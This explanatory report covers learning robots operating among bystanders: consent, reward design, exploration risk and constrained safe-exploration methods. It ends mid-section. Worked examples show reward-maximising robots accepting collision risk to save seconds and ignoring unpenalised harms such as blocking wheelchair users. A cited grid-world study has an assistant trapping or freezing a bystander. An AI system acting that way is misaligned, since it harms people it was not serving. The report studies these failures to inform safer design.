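# Consent and bystander interests when robots learn in shared human spaces

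## Learning robots, shared spaces and the people in them

A learning robot is one whose behaviour changes with data from its own operation, either on board while it works or later, when engineers retrain its software. Developers are deploying these robots on pavements and in shops, hospitals and homes. The robots improve by acting among people, many of whom never agreed to help. A *bystander* is a person near the robot who has neither chosen to use it nor agreed to take part in its training or testing. The open questions are what harm a learning robot can do to a bystander, what limits that harm, and whether the operator needs the bystander's consent or a substitute for it.

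Suppose a woman is walking to work along a narrow pavement when a delivery robot comes the other way. It has six wheels, stands about knee-high and weighs around 35 kg, like the robots that Pelikan, Reeves and Cantarutti followed through Milton Keynes and Northampton in England for *Encountering Autonomous Robots on Public Streets* (2023). She moves towards the wall and the robot rolls past. In those few seconds, a heavy machine came close enough to hit her legs, its cameras pointed at her, and she gave up her part of the pavement. Weeks later, an engineer may add the log of the encounter to the training data for the next version of the robot's software.

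Her stepping aside is probably typical. For *Hello, I'm Delivering. Let Me Pass By*, Cheon and Shin (2026) walked alongside delivery robots for a week in each of two Seoul districts. They found that people consistently gave way, while the robots rarely did. The robots sounded a car horn or played a recorded voice asking people to let them through. In the busier district, where people walked fast and looked straight ahead, pedestrians often missed the robot until the last moment, and near-collisions were frequent. Cheon and Shin call these findings partial, since their paper mainly sets out a method, and they give no rates. But Pelikan and colleagues describe much the same behaviour in England, where people on the street in effect let the robots pass, mostly while paying them little attention.

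The pedestrian has an interest in her bodily safety, her privacy, her property and her use of the space. The cameras that steer the robot can also record her, and the robot may clip a bag she has put down or a bicycle she has parked (a home has many more breakable things). A robot can also obstruct her use of the space without touching anyone. In late August 2026, a cluster of robots from the delivery company Coco blocked a Chicago pavement. According to ABC7 San Francisco's *Delivery robots clog up Chicago sidewalk after 'deployment error'* (2026), Coco blamed an error that made several robots reroute at once as they left their station. A runner can go round such a cluster, but someone in a wheelchair may not be able to. *Co-design Accessible Public Robots* (2024), a study with people with mobility disabilities and robot developers, warns that delivery robots may become obstacles on walkways.

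Meetings like this one are now routine in some cities. Starship Technologies' *Autonomous Delivery Moves Into the Mainstream* (2026) reports that the company has more than 3,000 robots in some 300 locations across eight countries, making over 125,000 road crossings a day. In June Starship Technologies (2026) announced that it would wind down its work on US university campuses, which its chief executive called "closed, controlled environments", and move over 1,200 robots to grocery delivery in Europe and the United States. That changes who the bystanders are. A university can at least write to everyone on its campus, but nobody has a contact list for the people who use a pavement. Counts of "deployed" robots can also overstate how many are in daily use. Serve Robotics (2026), a US competitor, has deployed more than 2,000, but on average only 792 made deliveries on a given day in the second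 quarter of 2026.

### How a robot learns

All the methods below produce a *policy*, the rule a robot uses to turn what it senses into actions. The policy is usually a neural network. The methods differ in where the training signal comes from.

In reinforcement learning the signal is a score. Nagahisa, Matsumoto and colleagues (2026), in *Incremental Residual Reinforcement Learning Toward Real-World Learning for Social Navigation*, give a compact example, a robot that learns to reach a destination through a group of walkers. At each moment the robot is in a *state*, the set of facts its policy works from. Here the state holds the position and direction of the goal, the robot's own velocity, and four numbers for each pedestrian, two for position and two for relative velocity. The *action* is the velocity the robot adopts next. A *reward function*, the formula that scores outcomes, then gives:

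- 1 for reaching the goal;
- −0.25 for a collision;
- 0.125 × (d − 0.2) when the gap d to the nearest person is under 0.2 metres, which is a penalty of at most 0.025;
- 0 otherwise.

Engineers choose the reward values, and their choice affects how close the robot will come to people. The robot learns by changing its policy to increase the expected total reward over a trip. Most systems also multiply each reward by a discount factor for every step of delay, so that early success counts for more.

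The formula doesn't specify how to get past a pedestrian, so the robot has to learn this by *exploration*, which means trying actions whose results are uncertain in order to learn from them. In this design, the policy outputs a bell curve over velocities, and the robot draws its action at random from the curve. A second network, the critic, estimates how much reward will follow. After every step, the software uses the result to correct the critic and shifts the policy towards actions that the critic scores more highly, with a bonus for keeping the curve wide. The software adds the learned velocity, as a correction, to the output of a fixed rule that treats people as sources of a repelling force. In simulation with five walkers, the robot collided in 19.4% of runs with the fixed rule alone, and in 1.2% with the combined policy after 100,000 training runs.

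Learning from demonstrations needs no score. A person drives the robot through the task, often by teleoperation (control from a distance, usually through the robot's cameras), and the software trains the policy to reproduce what the person did in each situation. This is gentler on anyone nearby because a human chooses the robot's actions during data collection, but the robot learns only what someone has shown it. Stachowicz, Ignatova and Levine (2025), in *Lifelong Autonomous Improvement of Navigation Foundation Models in the Wild*, observe that a robot trained by imitation cannot improve by itself from experience on the job. Their navigation model, LiReN, first learns by reinforcement from stored data and then keeps learning in the place where it works.

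A company with many robots can also retrain on the fleet's logs. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) describes a system of up to 96 robots that share one policy. Operators mark each run as a success or a failure, and the software stores the successful runs from every robot together. When a run fails, the software takes up to three seconds of what the robot sensed shortly before the end and searches the store for the most similar stretches of successful runs, typically ten. It then trains more heavily on the actions in those stretches. On a phone-packaging task, this raised the success rate from 79.2% to 98.3%. Packing phones is very different from moving among strangers, but the method shows that the moments just before a failure are especially useful to a developer. If a delivery company used something similar, its software would use what a robot sensed in the few seconds before it bumped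 into a pedestrian to search the successful runs.

### Exploring and collecting data

Two robots that look identical to a pedestrian can affect her quite differently, depending on how they learn. If a robot explores as it moves around her, its movement is partly a trial, and her body is one source of uncertainty about the result, so learning adds physical risk. If a robot runs a fixed policy and only records, it can still hit her, but the recording does not make a collision more likely because the robot would have moved the same way without it. In that case, learning mainly raises questions about who keeps the images, for how long, and what they are used to train.

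Physical risk and privacy risk do not necessarily rise together. The robot that Nagahisa and colleagues built updates its policy from only the latest moment and stores no past experience, so the learning itself requires no archive of data about pedestrians. A robot that never tries anything new may need a very large archive of such data.

Fleet learning blurs the distinction between training a robot and deploying it. In *Learning while Deploying*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) contrast the older cycle, where engineers collect data and train a robot before deploying it, with a system where 16 two-armed robots keep working while a central learner updates their shared policy and periodically sends out new versions. The robots practised tasks such as restocking groceries and making tea, and reached an average success rate of 95%, typically after a few hours of real-world interaction. Such a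 robot may follow one version of its policy all afternoon, but that version may be new to everyone it meets, so frequent updates are a kind of trial even when the robot isn't experimenting with individual movements.

The big pavement robot fleets seem to learn mostly from data they collect as they operate. Starship Technologies says that each road crossing feeds a "continuous learning loop" that improves perception, navigation and safety. That describes retraining on logs and does not suggest that the robots try out movements on pedestrians to see what happens.

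### Why developers do not stay in simulation

Until recently, the standard view was that robots that move among people should make their mistakes in simulation. *SocNavGym* (2023), which introduced a simulator for training them, called learning in the real world unfeasible because the algorithms lacked safety guarantees and needed too much data. Three years later, Nagahisa and colleagues had a robot adapting to unfamiliar surroundings as it drove, with all the computing done on board. However, learning quickly does not give a robot safety guarantees.

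They argue against relying on simulation because pedestrian behaviour and social norms vary too much from place to place for anyone to program in advance. The Seoul fieldwork supports this even within a single city. People in the central district hurried past with their eyes up, and almost no one stopped for the robot, while people on the outskirts strolled and some stopped to look at it. A robot tuned to pedestrians in one district would encounter different behaviour a few miles away.

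Simulated people also don't respond realistically to the robot. Real pedestrians and robots continuously adjust to each other by yielding, hesitating or changing plans. *RANGER* (2026), which trains a navigation policy partly in simulation, acknowledges that its virtual pedestrians do not fully take the robot into account, which may keep the policy from learning subtler interactions. Rare events are another problem. Wang and colleagues argue that deployed robots keep encountering objects, requests and failures that no fixed set of training data covers.

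These are good reasons to expect that some field learning will remain, but they only weakly support doing much of it early, since simulation can still remove most of a robot's clumsiness before it meets anyone. Field data can also be biased. If people nearly always step aside, as they did in Seoul, the logs will contain very little evidence of what happens when someone can't, and a policy trained on those logs may come to rely on people moving out of the way.

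### Users, workers and bystanders

A *user* is someone who chose to use the robot, such as a customer who picked robot delivery in an app or a householder who bought a domestic robot. A *worker* deals with the robot as part of a job, like the café employee who loads the coffee or the company employee who followed the robots at a distance in central Seoul to monitor them. Workers usually know what the robot is and may have had training, but an employee's agreement counts for less if they would lose their job by refusing.

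Everyone else nearby is a bystander. Researchers on human-robot interaction use several terms for these people, and Pelikan and colleagues collect some of them, including "incidentally copresent persons", meaning people who happen to be there. Reeves, in *Understanding Robot Autonomy in Public*, lists people pushing buggies, people on mobility scooters, window cleaners and cyclists among those his team met on delivery routes. Whatever they are doing around the robot, they are bystanders because they have not chosen to take part in its training. A passer-by who presses the crossing button for a waiting robot, as one was filmed doing in England, has helped it but has not signed up to train it, and so remains a bystander.

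An owner's decision to buy a home robot does not count as consent from a dinner guest, who comes within range of its cameras and may not know they are on. Abbo, Belpaeme and Spitale (2025), in *Concerns and Values in Human-Robot Interactions*, reviewed 43 publications, most of them on health care, education or the home, and found concerns that robots invade bystanders' privacy and that their constant presence intrudes on private space. A child who lives in the home is a harder case. The child may play with the robot every day and so look like its keenest user, but a small child cannot consent to take part in training, so it makes more sense to treat the child as a bystander for whom a parent may decide, within limits.

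Serve Robotics moved into hospital robots in 2026 by buying Diligent Robotics. In a hospital, a robot affects people who did not choose it. The hospital signs the contract and the nurses work with the robot. A patient on a trolley in the corridor does neither, and cannot move away from it as a pedestrian could by crossing the road.

A customer who orders dinner through an app and chooses a robot over a human courier is a user of the robot. A customer who learns about the robot only when it arrives has chosen a meal but not the robot, and remains a bystander at least until they unlock the lid. Even a willing user has agreed only to a delivery, not to appear in training data.

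*Informed consent* is voluntary agreement by a competent person who understands what is proposed and can refuse or withdraw. It fails if any one of several conditions is not met. Someone must disclose the purpose, the risks and what will happen to the data. The person must be able to understand and weigh this information, and must in fact understand it. They must be free of pressure and able to refuse without penalty. They must actually agree, and silence or mere presence is not agreement. They must also be able to withdraw later, which for a learning robot raises the question of what to do about a policy already trained on data about them.

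Researchers who study robots in public also face the practical difficulty of getting consent from bystanders. For *Peek into the 'White-Box'* (2025), a team put a robot that needed help on a university campus and filmed the spot from about five metres away. They interviewed passers-by who engaged with the robot but, following common practice for research in public places, did not seek consent from people the study included only incidentally. On one main path, an average of 28 people a minute went by, or roughly 9,300 over five and a half hours. The team recorded ten engagements there in that time.

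## How a robot's trial and error puts people at risk

Several times a second, a robot that learns by reinforcement on a busy path senses its surroundings, acts, receives a score and adjusts its policy. Any of these steps can put the people around it at risk.

### One learning cycle

A robot that is learning as it drives towards the woman on the narrow pavement must first detect her. In the April 2026 experiment by Nagahisa and colleagues, the robot found people with a laser scanner and a detection network. The network often mistook fixed objects for people, so the team added a filter that discards stationary objects. This reduces false alarms, but a filter of this kind might also discard a person who has stopped to let the robot pass. Training can't teach the policy to avoid her if it never receives her position.

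The robot chooses a velocity with some randomness so that it explores. Most of the random changes are too small to notice, but in a tight gap even a small swerve can cause contact. If the amount of randomness is fixed, a large swerve is as likely next to a person as on an empty pavement.

The robot may also have practised with people who move aside, but she is reading a message or steering a buggy and may not. Su, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Integrating Offline Pre-Training with Online Fine-Tuning*, warn that stored data often doesn't cover everything pedestrians do, and that this mismatch can lead to aggressive or unsafe decisions. They also point out that policies are poor early in training, which makes exploration most dangerous then.

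Suppose the robot clips her leg. The reward for that moment is −0.25, and the software now corrects the critic's estimate of future reward. Leaving aside the bonus for randomness, the correction depends on this quantity:

error = reward now + γ × (estimate for the next moment) − (estimate for this moment)

Here γ is the discount factor. If the critic rated the robot's move at 0.6 and the collision ends the trip, the error is −0.25 − 0.6 = −0.85. The software lowers its estimate and makes the move less likely next time. If the robot had missed her by 10 centimetres, the penalty would have been 0.0125, and the trip would have continued towards its reward of 1. The software would have scored the move as nearly a success even if it had badly frightened her.

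A robot that learns by trial and error finds out that a move is dangerous mainly by making it, and any mistakes that training in simulation didn't eliminate happen near real people.

Updating the robot's neural network can also make its behaviour worse. The network uses the same parameters in many situations, so a correction that helps in one can do damage in another. In simulations by Nagahisa and colleagues, two rival methods sometimes collapsed in the middle of training, and their average total reward per run fell to zero. If this happened to a robot learning on a pavement, passers-by would face a robot that performed worse than it did when it left the depot.

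### Learning with virtual pedestrians

The April experiment tested what happens when a robot meets people unlike those it trained with. The team first trained the policy for 100,000 runs in simulation, with two walkers who knew where the robot was and moved to avoid it. Then they put the robot on a real floor with two walkers who ignored it, and let it learn for another 100 runs.

The walkers in those 100 runs were virtual. A real robot drove across an empty floor while software fed it the positions of simulated people. The team did this because they considered it highly impractical to keep people walking around a robot for such long periods. It also meant that the robot could not hit anyone while it learned. Real pedestrians took part only in tests before and after the runs.

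| | Virtual pedestrians (50 runs) | Physical pedestrians (30 runs) |
|---|---|---|
| Runs ending in a collision | 44% before, 18% after | 60% before, 40% after |
| Runs reaching the goal | 52% before, 82% after | 40% before, 60% after |
| Average time | 6.56 s before, 7.30 s after | 8.75 s before, 9.01 s after |

In simulation, the robot could pass in front of people because they adjusted to it. When it tried this with people who didn't adjust, it hit them. It improved with the extra training by learning to let them go first, which Nagahisa and colleagues think is the main reason that the trips took longer.

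The result with virtual pedestrians is hard to attribute to chance. The result with physical pedestrians is weaker. Collisions fell from 18 in 30 runs before training to 12 in 30 afterwards, and a gap that large would occur more than one time in ten even if training had no effect. A robot that collides in 40% of runs is also far too unsafe for a pavement. The test was deliberately hard, so these rates don't predict what would happen on a street. But they do suggest that a robot's good record in simulation can depend heavily on simulated people getting out of its way, much as pedestrians in Seoul did for delivery robots.

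### When a collision is worth the risk

A worked example shows what trade-off the reward in this experiment creates between arriving, which earns 1, and colliding, which costs 0.25. Suppose the robot can either wait for a pedestrian to pass or cut in front of her. Cutting in front saves two seconds but carries a probability p of hitting her. The example rests on these assumptions:

- every second of delay multiplies a reward by 0.95;
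- a collision ends the trip;
- a collision would come at the same moment as the arrival it prevents;
- waiting carries no risk, and the small penalty for closeness does not apply.

Measured from the moment when the faster trip would end, cutting in front has an expected reward of (1 − p) × 1 + p × (−0.25) = 1 − 1.25p, and waiting has a reward of 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.9025. Cutting in front therefore has the higher expected reward for any p below about 8%. A robot that maximised this reward would accept roughly one collision in every 13 attempts to save two seconds.

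The discount is an assumption, but a realistic one. One method in the team's simulations reached the goal every time, in 7.78 seconds on average, with an average return of 0.691, which implies a discount of about 0.95 per second. The reward is not unusual either. Su and colleagues use one that gives 2 for arrival and the same −0.25 for a collision, which would raise the limit slightly, to 8.7%.

A larger penalty helps a great deal. A penalty of 10 for a collision lowers the limit to about 0.9%. No finite penalty brings it to zero, and a very large one can make the robot stop moving. A robot that stands still scores 0 under this formula. With a penalty of 100, the expected score for crossing a crowd falls below 0 once the unavoidable risk exceeds about 1%, so the robot would do best to stay where it is, even if that is the middle of the pavement.

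In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) recommend that designers find the level of risk at which a reward makes two choices equally good, and compare it with the risk that people consider acceptable. They developed eight checks and applied them to rewards from 19 publications on automated driving. Most of the rewards, and in some tests all of them, failed the first three checks, which include the risk comparison.

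The penalty also doesn't vary with the severity of the collision, so a robot receives −0.25 whether it brushes someone's sleeve or knocks her down. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) suggests including the vehicle's speed at impact, so that worse collisions are penalized more. The review also found that the main safety standards for vehicles do not define safety in a form that a reward designer could use.

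The reward in the worked example is a training signal, and other safeguards can override what the policy proposes. Engineers can cap the robot's speed or add a safety filter, a separate component that checks each action and replaces it if it would break a safety limit. They can also refuse to release a policy that collides too often, whatever its score. So 8% is not the risk that a finished robot would take. But if the reward favors risky moves, the policy will keep proposing them, and safety will then depend on the override. A robot that keeps learning in the field will also become more likely to repeat any risky move that usually works.

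When a robot tries cutting in front of a pedestrian, the outcome depends partly on how she reacts. If she jumps back in time, the robot gets the full reward for arriving early, and its software learns that cutting in front of people is fairly safe.

### Learning among people in a café

In *SELFI*, Hirose, Shah and colleagues (2024) trained an earlier, camera-guided robot among real people in three areas of one building: an entrance with a café, a busy entrance hall, and a loop of narrow corridors and desks. The robot drove laps for up to two hours.

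In SELFI, the robot's first policy came from 80 hours of recorded driving with more than 4,000 encounters between robots and people. SELFI keeps the objective behind that policy, which already penalised disturbing pedestrians, and learns only a correction to it. The correction starts out small, so the robot at first drives much as it did before. The robot chose an action three times a second, and a person walking at a normal pace covers almost half a metre between two such decisions. It added random noise to each action and sent the results to a workstation. The workstation returned a revised policy about once a minute, so anyone who sat in the café for an hour of training was in the room with around 60 versions of the policy.

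The robot's reward increased with its speed towards the next waypoint. The reward fell by 0.3 when the bumper registered a collision, by 0.3 when the robot drove over an uneven floor, such as a rubber mat, and by 0.1 when it came within half a metre of a person. Hitting a person therefore reduced the reward by 0.4 at the moment of impact, only 0.1 more than driving over a mat.

Human operators could take over when the robot got into trouble. With SELFI, they intervened less and less, and almost never by the fifteenth lap. With the rival methods, interventions became more frequent over the first few laps before declining, and the robots still needed a few at the end. Those robots initially got worse in a building that people were using. The team did not always follow or watch the robot during training, because they wanted pedestrians to behave naturally. This probably improved the data, but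 it also reduced supervision.

For the final comparison, the team asked participants to walk along set paths and ran each method for five laps in each area. With SELFI, the robot hit people an average of 0.2 times per lap, or three times in 15 laps. The next best method averaged 0.8 hits per lap, and a version of residual learning, the general approach that Nagahisa and colleagues later used, averaged 3.2. SELFI also cut the time the robot spent too close to people from 18 seconds to 8. In a separate trial, twelve people from the campus rated the robots on nine questions, and SELFI scored significantly better on four.

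SELFI was clearly the safest of the methods the team compared, but the two-hour figure understates how much robot traffic the café saw, because the team collected 50 hours of data there while looking for good settings. They acknowledge that the right balance between the old objective and the learned correction can't be predicted, and that finding it takes some trial and error with real robots. The university's committee on human subjects determined that the study was not human-subjects research under US federal rules, which protect only the people they count as participants.

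### Adapting without a dip in performance

By September 2026, the group behind the April experiment had developed a method to reduce the dip in performance by changing what the robot explores. In *Performance-Preserving Online Adaptation in Social Navigation via Diffusion Steering*, Nagahisa, Matsumoto and colleagues (2026) argue that needless exploration may delay the robot and also distress or endanger the people around it.

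Suppose a robot could safely pass a pedestrian on either side. A policy that draws actions from a single bell curve can centre the curve on only one of these options, and a random deviation may take the robot towards the person in the middle. A diffusion policy instead starts with random numbers, called noise, and refines them into an action in a few steps. Different noise can produce quite different actions, such as passing on the left or on the right. The team trained a diffusion policy to imitate successful runs in simulation and then froze it. After that, the robot learned only which noise to feed into the policy, so it explored by trying other actions that the frozen policy could already produce.

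In simulation, ordinary residual learning and one other method became markedly worse during training, either temporarily or throughout. Diffusion steering dipped only slightly, early in training, in a difficult scenario with 15 pedestrians. The team then trained a physical robot to keep to one side over 500 runs among virtual pedestrians in a six-by-nine-metre space. With diffusion steering, its success rate had only small drops. The closest competing method got a higher return, but its success rate fell substantially in the keep-left task. The reward in these tasks subtracted 0.25 for breaking the local convention, the same as for a collision, so a robot can score well by keeping to the correct side even if it reaches its destination less often.

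Diffusion steering seems to be an improvement for people nearby, because it limits how strange the robot's experiments can get. However, Nagahisa and colleagues have not yet tested the learning process around physical pedestrians. The method also keeps any flaws in the frozen policy. If that policy can produce only actions that suit people who make way, more exploration won't find one that suits people who don't.

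### What the reward leaves out

Even a robot that never hits anyone can make things worse for the people around it. AI safety researchers call this kind of harm a *negative side effect*. If the reward omits something a bystander cares about, the robot scores the same whether or not it respects that interest, so a tiny gain elsewhere can determine what it does. With the discount assumed above, arriving a tenth of a second sooner raises the value of a trip by about 0.5%. This reward has no penalty for forcing a pedestrian off the kerb, blocking a wheelchair user or filming a child, so a robot that maximised it would do any of these to save a tenth of a second.

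*Be Considerate* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2021) quotes a 2016 warning by Amodei and colleagues that a narrow objective "may implicitly express indifference over other aspects of the environment". One of the checks by Knox and colleagues is to look for outcomes that people care about but the reward leaves out. They list pedestrians, cyclists and residents among those with a stake in how a car drives.

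How often does helping one person get in another's way? Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, studied this in small grid worlds, each with a user, a bystander and an assistant trained only to help the user. They measured a person's *empowerment*, which is roughly how much her choices affect what happens next. In symbols, it is I(A; S), the mutual information between her next few actions A and the situation S that follows them. If every choice she could make leads to the same result, her empowerment is zero. The harm to the bystander is then:

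disempowerment = (bystander's empowerment with a reference assistant) − (bystander's empowerment with the trained assistant)

Compared with a reference assistant that acted at random, the trained assistant disempowered the bystander in between 27% and 96% of 400 random layouts, depending on its abilities and objective. Sometimes it stopped on the square that the bystander was trying to reach. In one layout it left her trapped in a corner, because freeing her did nothing for the user. The 96% rate came from an assistant that could freeze the bystander for three time steps and tried to infer the user's goal. Yang and colleagues suspect that her movements were noise to the assistant, and that freezing her removed that noise. An assistant with the same abilities but the objective of maximising the user's empowerment disempowered the bystander in 27% of layouts, so the objective can matter as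 much as the abilities. The layouts were cramped five-by-five grids where getting in the way is easy, so the percentages are a poor guide to how often this would happen on a real pavement.

### Putting other people into the objective

An obvious remedy is to include other people's interests in the reward. In the basic version by Alamdari and colleagues, the robot gets its normal reward until it finishes its task. At the last step it gets this:

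α₁ × r₁ + γ × α₂ × Σ P(V) × V(s′)

In this formula, r₁ is the robot's own reward and s′ is the state in which it leaves the world. Each V is a guess at how well someone else could do from that state, P(V) is the probability that the guess is right, and the sum runs over all the guesses. The team calls the weights α₁ and α₂ caring coefficients. The first sets how much the robot's own task counts, and the second sets how much other people's prospects count, so the robot ignores everyone else if α₂ is zero.

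This version suits a robot that finishes before other people need the space. *Being Considerate as a Pathway Towards Pluralistic Alignment for Agentic AI* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a robot chef that should clean up a shared student kitchen and leave some milk for others. On a pavement everyone acts at once, so the robot needs a second version, which adds a weighted share of other people's expected reward to the robot's own reward at every moment.

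The team tested the second version in a simulated workshop with a single key. With α₂ close to zero, the robot left with the key, and another agent could not finish its work. Once α₂ rose above about 0.011, the robot put the key back, which lowered its own score by 1 point and left the other agent 90 points better off. When α₂ was above 1, the robot let the other agent use the key first, but their combined score was no higher than before. A robot may therefore be able to provide much of the benefit to others with very little loss to itself, at least where it knows what they need.

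In one variant of the formula, the robot loses reward for leaving people worse off than at the start but gains nothing for leaving them better off. This seems the best fit for bystanders, who have a stronger claim to be left alone than to be helped. However, the robot may still harm someone if it does enough good elsewhere to make up for it. Another variant is based only on the worst case. This could protect someone whose needs an average would hide, such as a wheelchair user in a crowd of fast walkers, but one very unlikely guess about what somebody wants could then dominate the robot's behaviour. A third variant rewards the robot for keeping other people's options open, measured by the number of tasks they could still begin.

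All of this assumes that the robot has some idea of what other people want. Alamdari and colleagues say they have not tried to solve the problem of estimating this realistically, but they suggest watching the environment, running simulations or asking large numbers of people. Watching would mean recording bystanders more closely, which some might not welcome. *Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning* (2019) instead projects the robot's own rewards onto others, as if it were in their place. That may work for shared interests, like getting somewhere quickly, but it won't reveal that a person minds being filmed, because nothing in the robot's reward corresponds to that.

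If a robot is penalized at its last step for the state in which it leaves things, it may also score better by never finishing. Alamdari and colleagues prove that this can't happen if every step carries a penalty, there is no discounting, and the robot can always find a way to finish. But most navigation systems, including the ones described above, use discounting.

The hardest problem is probably choosing how much weight the robot should give each person's interests. Different people's gains and losses have no common scale, and Alamdari and colleagues concede that suitable weights may be difficult to find. Someone could also set the weights so that the robot works against certain people. Yang and colleagues tried the simplest choice, counting the user and the bystander equally. In the 106 layouts where the original assistant had disempowered the bystander, the new objective increased the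 bystander's empowerment in 52% and made no significant difference in the rest. The user's reward fell significantly. For a company that sells robot deliveries, that would mean slower trips, and the same company sets the weights. With several bystanders, the robot would need to know what each one can do, which Yang and colleagues say may be unrealistic.

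## Technical limits on exploration near people

When a reward merely penalises collisions, a large enough saving of time can outweigh a small enough risk to a pedestrian. The main alternative in reinforcement learning is to take harm out of the reward and set a limit on it. Engineers then describe the task as a *constrained Markov decision process*. An ordinary Markov decision process consists of states, actions, a reward, and the probabilities that each action will lead from one state to another. The constrained version adds a cost, c, for whatever the robot should avoid, and a budget, d:

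maximise E[Σ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ)] while keeping E[Σ γᵗ c(sₜ, aₜ)] ≤ d

Here E is the average over all the trips a policy might produce, r is the reward, and γ is the discount factor. If touching someone counts as 1 toward the budget, everything else counts as 0 and there is no discounting, a budget of 0.01 allows an average of one contact per 100 trips. The policy may not exceed that average, however much time it would save. But contacts within the budget carry no penalty, so if taking risks makes the robot faster, training will tend to use up the whole budget.

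### What the limit applies to

Engineers can limit the average harm per trip, the probability that a trip includes any violation, or each action. If one robot brushes against someone on 100 of its 10,000 trips, and each contact counts as 1 unit of harm, its average is 0.01 units per trip. A second robot that makes 9,999 perfect trips and breaks someone's hip on the last, counted as 100 units, has the same average. Measured by the probability of a violation, the second robot is 100 times safer, because this measure ignores severity.

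A limit on every action forbids any move that could take the robot out of a set of safe states. This is closest to what a pedestrian would want, but it is also the hardest limit to satisfy, because the robot must predict the result of each move and, in a crowd, may have no permitted move.

*Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues, 2026) shows that a limit on average cost can stand in for a limit on the probability of a violation if engineers choose the costs carefully. The conversion is exact only without discounting, which gives later violations less weight. For a ten-second run of 500 steps with a discount factor of 0.99 per step, the paper's formula turns a nominal 1% limit into a guarantee of only about 30%. Engineers can compensate by tightening the cost limit, but this makes the robot more cautious.

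Limits on averages and probabilities also don't restrict how collisions are distributed among people. Suppose a robot makes 200 trips a day and may hit someone on at most 1% of them. It has learned to rely on people stepping aside, so it hits a blind man both times it meets him each day and hits nobody else. Two trips in 200 is exactly 1%, so the policy satisfies the limit.

Training may shift risk towards people who are blind or frail. Waiting for a slow walker takes longer, so cutting in front of one saves more time. A policy allowed a fixed number of collisions overall would tend to risk them where caution causes the longest delays. Engineers could set a separate limit for each group, and Mestres and colleagues note that their framework extends to several constraints. But the robot would have to recognise who is blind or frail, and the developer would need enough data on encounters with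 them to estimate the risk.

### How small risks add up

A seemingly strict limit per trip can still allow a lot of harm. If a robot makes 200 trips a day, a 1% limit on the chance of a violation per trip allows an average of two violations a day, or 730 a year. If the trips are independent and each carries the full 1% risk, the chance of at least one violation on a given day is 87%.

A bystander's risk depends on how often she meets the robot. If each meeting carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of contact, then for someone who meets the robot 500 times a year, the chance of at least one contact is 1 − 0.9999⁵⁰⁰, or about 5%, in a year and 39% over ten years. For a visitor who meets it five times, the chance is 0.05%.

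These figures assume that everyone faces the same risk at each meeting. But the average of 1 in 10,000 might come entirely from the 1% of people whom the robot's sensors handle badly. Each of them would then face a risk of 1 in 100 per meeting, and would almost certainly be hit at least once in 500 meetings.

A developer could set a limit on the yearly risk to one person and use it to calculate the risk allowed per meeting. For a regular passer-by who meets the robot 500 times a year, keeping the yearly chance of contact to 1 in 1,000 requires a risk of no more than 1 in 500,000 per meeting. Showing this with 95% confidence would take about 1.5 million meetings without contact. The recordings used for the café robot's first policy contained a little over 4,000 meetings.

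### Starting from a cautious policy

Many constrained learning algorithms satisfy the limit only after training. This does little to protect people who meet the robot during training, so researchers working on *safe exploration* try to keep every training run within the limit.

*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) describes SOOPER, a method that starts with a slow but safe policy trained in simulation or on stored data. SOOPER also learns a model of how the robot moves. In practice, this model is a group of neural networks, and the software treats it as uncertain where the networks disagree.

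Before each action, the software adds the cost so far on this run to a pessimistic estimate of the future cost if the robot takes the action and then follows the cautious policy. If the total is below the budget d, the robot takes the action. Otherwise, it switches to the cautious policy. With a budget of 1 and a cost so far of 0.6, the robot could take an action with an estimated future cost of 0.3 but not one with 0.5.

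Between real runs, the software trains in simulations run on the learned model. Each simulated run ends when the cautious policy would have stepped in, and the software credits the run with the reward that policy would have received. The robot therefore learns to act without the cautious policy wherever it can safely do better. The software also adds a bonus for uncertain situations, which steers the robot towards experiences that will improve the model.

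Wendl and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the expected cost stays within the budget on every run. The proof needs several assumptions:

- the cautious policy is safe under every version of the robot's behaviour that the engineers consider plausible;
- the model's margins of error contain the truth;
- random disturbances are independent from one moment to the next;
- a small change in the situation or the action changes the outcome only slightly.

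A car on an empty track may come close to satisfying these conditions, but people generally don't. A child who starts running after a ball keeps running, so errors in predicting the child's movement are not independent from one moment to the next. A slight swerve by the robot may also make one person walk on and another jump into the road.

In the hardware test, a remote-controlled race car learned to reach a goal behind three tyres, with software steering it 60 times a second. The task involved no people. Over five repetitions, the car never exceeded its safety limit and ultimately earned about twice the reward of the cautious policy.

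### Checking many possible models

A cautious policy is safe only if the engineers' model of the robot is roughly right. In *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026) address this uncertainty by sampling many possible models of how the robot responds to commands. The software accepts a new policy only if its expected safety penalty is below a set limit, with a margin to spare, in every model. After each run, the software adjusts any model that conflicts with the new data. As the models become more alike, policies that once looked too risky become acceptable.

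The method also requires each new policy to visit situations where the models are still uncertain. Exploration ends when no safe policy can collect enough new information, whereas open-ended learning on a pavement has no such stopping point.

The guarantee is again that, with high probability, the expected cost stays within the budget on every run. It requires independent random disturbances, a known bound on how wrong the starting model can be, and at least one policy that is safe under all plausible models. It also requires enough random draws that at least one is close to the truth. Suppose a draw has an even chance of being close on each number that describes the situation. With ten numbers, about 3,000 draws would give 95% confidence that one is close on all ten, and with 20 numbers, over three million would be needed. Nagahisa and colleagues' robot uses four numbers for each pedestrian,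 so a group of five adds 20. Vignola and colleagues acknowledge that the required number of draws can be large. They report that far fewer are enough in practice, but the proof does not cover the smaller number.

They also tested a race car with a tyre in its way, starting from recorded drives and using a group of neural networks as the set of models. They limited the kinetic energy the car could lose in collisions, so a hard crash counted for more than a light one. In three repetitions the car stayed within its limit, while a version that relied on the average of the networks' estimates of this loss lost more energy. The task again involved no people. The limit applied only to the average energy loss, and they leave limits on every state to future work.

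Both race-car methods assume that each run ends and the robot starts again from a fresh position. Someone can carry a model car back to the start, but a delivery robot that has blocked a doorway has to continue from there.

### Limiting the probability of a violation

The method that Mestres and colleagues published in November 2026 can limit the probability of any violation during a run. At each update, the software carries out a batch of runs with the current policy and uses them to estimate the reward, the violation rate, and how a small change to the policy would affect each. Of the changes that should keep the policy within the limit, it then picks the one closest to the change that would raise the reward fastest.

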